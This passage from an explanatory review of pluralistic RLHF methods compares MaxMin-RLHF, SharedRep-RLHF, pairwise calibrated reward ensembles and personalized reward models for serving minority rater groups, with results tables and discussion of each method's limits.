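The researchers tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a small model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72 percent of the time and the minority's 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

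| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58% | 60% |

The minority gained a lot at no loss to the majority. However, the test used only 50 prompts, and the algorithm sorted every simulated rater correctly within four rounds. Real raters in the same group often disagree, and individual raters are sometimes inconsistent, so they would be harder to sort.

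A deeper problem with looking for the lowest reward is that adding ten points to all of one group's rewards would leave its predicted choices the same but might make the algorithm ignore the group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) make the groups comparable by assuming a particular form for the rewards. Under their assumptions, they prove that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal model would vary its answers the most. That could be a group that the current model serves badly, but it could also be one with weak preferences or careless raters.

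MaxMin-RLHF serves small groups poorly, and these are the groups that most need protection. In a test based on film reviews, a minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before the model served it roughly as well as the majority. A group that supplies 1 percent of 10,000 comparisons has only 100 to train its reward model. That model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000.

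Their alternative lets groups learn from each other. All groups' rewards use the same set of features, and each group has its own weights:

reward for group g = w₁(g) × feature 1 + w₂(g) × feature 2 + …

Everyone's comparisons help determine the features, so a small group's comparisons only need to determine that group's weights. For example, if both younger and older raters dislike rambling answers, the younger raters' choices can teach the reward model to recognize rambling.

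Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks. For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. For math problems, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed by asking guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the groups' true preferences gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for math.

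| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On the math task, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15 percent of the data. Perhaps a group with enough data of its own loses something distinctive when it shares features with other groups. Random variation in training may also matter, since MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent one.

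Both tasks used small models and artificial preferences, and the researchers assumed the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. A developer without this information would have to find the groups first, and a group that makes up 1 percent of the raters is likely to be hard to find.

### Matching the split of opinion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid defining rater groups. They train a small set of weighted reward models so that the weighted share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer that answer. This fits the proportional standard.

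In the earlier example, 55 raters ranked three answers a, b, c and 45 ranked them b, c, a, and no single set of rewards could reproduce all three pairwise splits. Two reward models, one for each ranking, can reproduce them exactly when weighted 0.55 and 0.45.

With real data, the researchers train the first reward model on how the raters split, train the next on what the first got wrong, and adjust all the weights after each addition. Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but they prove that a small number is enough for a good approximation, however many raters there are. The number of models that guarantees a given error roughly doubles when that error is halved.

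In four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the splits among raters better than any single reward model could, and the gains leveled off at around six models. But the comparison counted only which answer each reward model ranked higher. A single model could therefore predict only unanimous choices, even though an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict a 60/40 split.

The set also doesn't show who the raters are. Suppose half of them want short, religious answers and the other half want long, secular ones. If the answers in each comparison differ only in length or only in religion, the raters will split 50/50 every time. Together, a reward model that favors long, religious answers and one that favors short, secular answers would fit the data perfectly, but neither would represent any of the raters. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the splits alone aren't enough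 to recover the true groups.

They also prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with raters overall without losing much accuracy. This would guard against extreme views, but it could also exclude a small group whose preferences are unusual but harmless. The method also needs ratings from several people for each pair of answers, which most developers haven't collected.

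The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model and decides how to use the resulting models. Picking one at random for each request, with probabilities set by the weights, would preserve the split of opinion. But the advice a family got on the care-home prompt would depend on luck, and the system could repeat the raters' mistakes on the medicine prompt as often as they made them. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

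The system could also present several views in one answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas a society considers acceptable. The man asking about his mother would get the case for respecting her wishes and the case for letting the family decide. Someone still has to judge which views are reasonable enough to include, and giving a fringe view equal space can make it look better supported than it is.

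### A different model for each user

If people want different answers, the developer could train a model that learns each user's preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled ratings serve an average user who may not exist. A personalized model could give brisk advice to one person and sympathy to another, so the minority would gain without the majority losing anything. Gârbacea cites results in which personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better than others on LaMP, a benchmark for personalization.

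Few users provide enough feedback to train a model from scratch. In their survey of voting and AI training, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead give all users the same few reward components and estimate each user's weights from a handful of choices. This resembles SharedRep-RLHF with one person in each group. Nobody has to define the groups, but the model will still fit people poorly if the shared components don't capture their tastes, and new users get the developer's default.

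Critics worry that a model that learns what people like will mostly tell them what they already believe. Gârbacea accepts that personalization could create filter bubbles, lock in people's current values and make manipulation easier, and proposes limiting personalization with safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules are probably enough for matters of style. On other questions, people who disagree about whose preferences should count will also disagree about who should write the rules.

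Personalization also works best when an answer affects only the person who asked. In the care-home example, the son is the user, but his mother may have to move. A model personalized to him would learn from his reactions but not hers. A rule requiring the model to always raise the mother's interests would give her some protection, but someone other than the user would have to write it.
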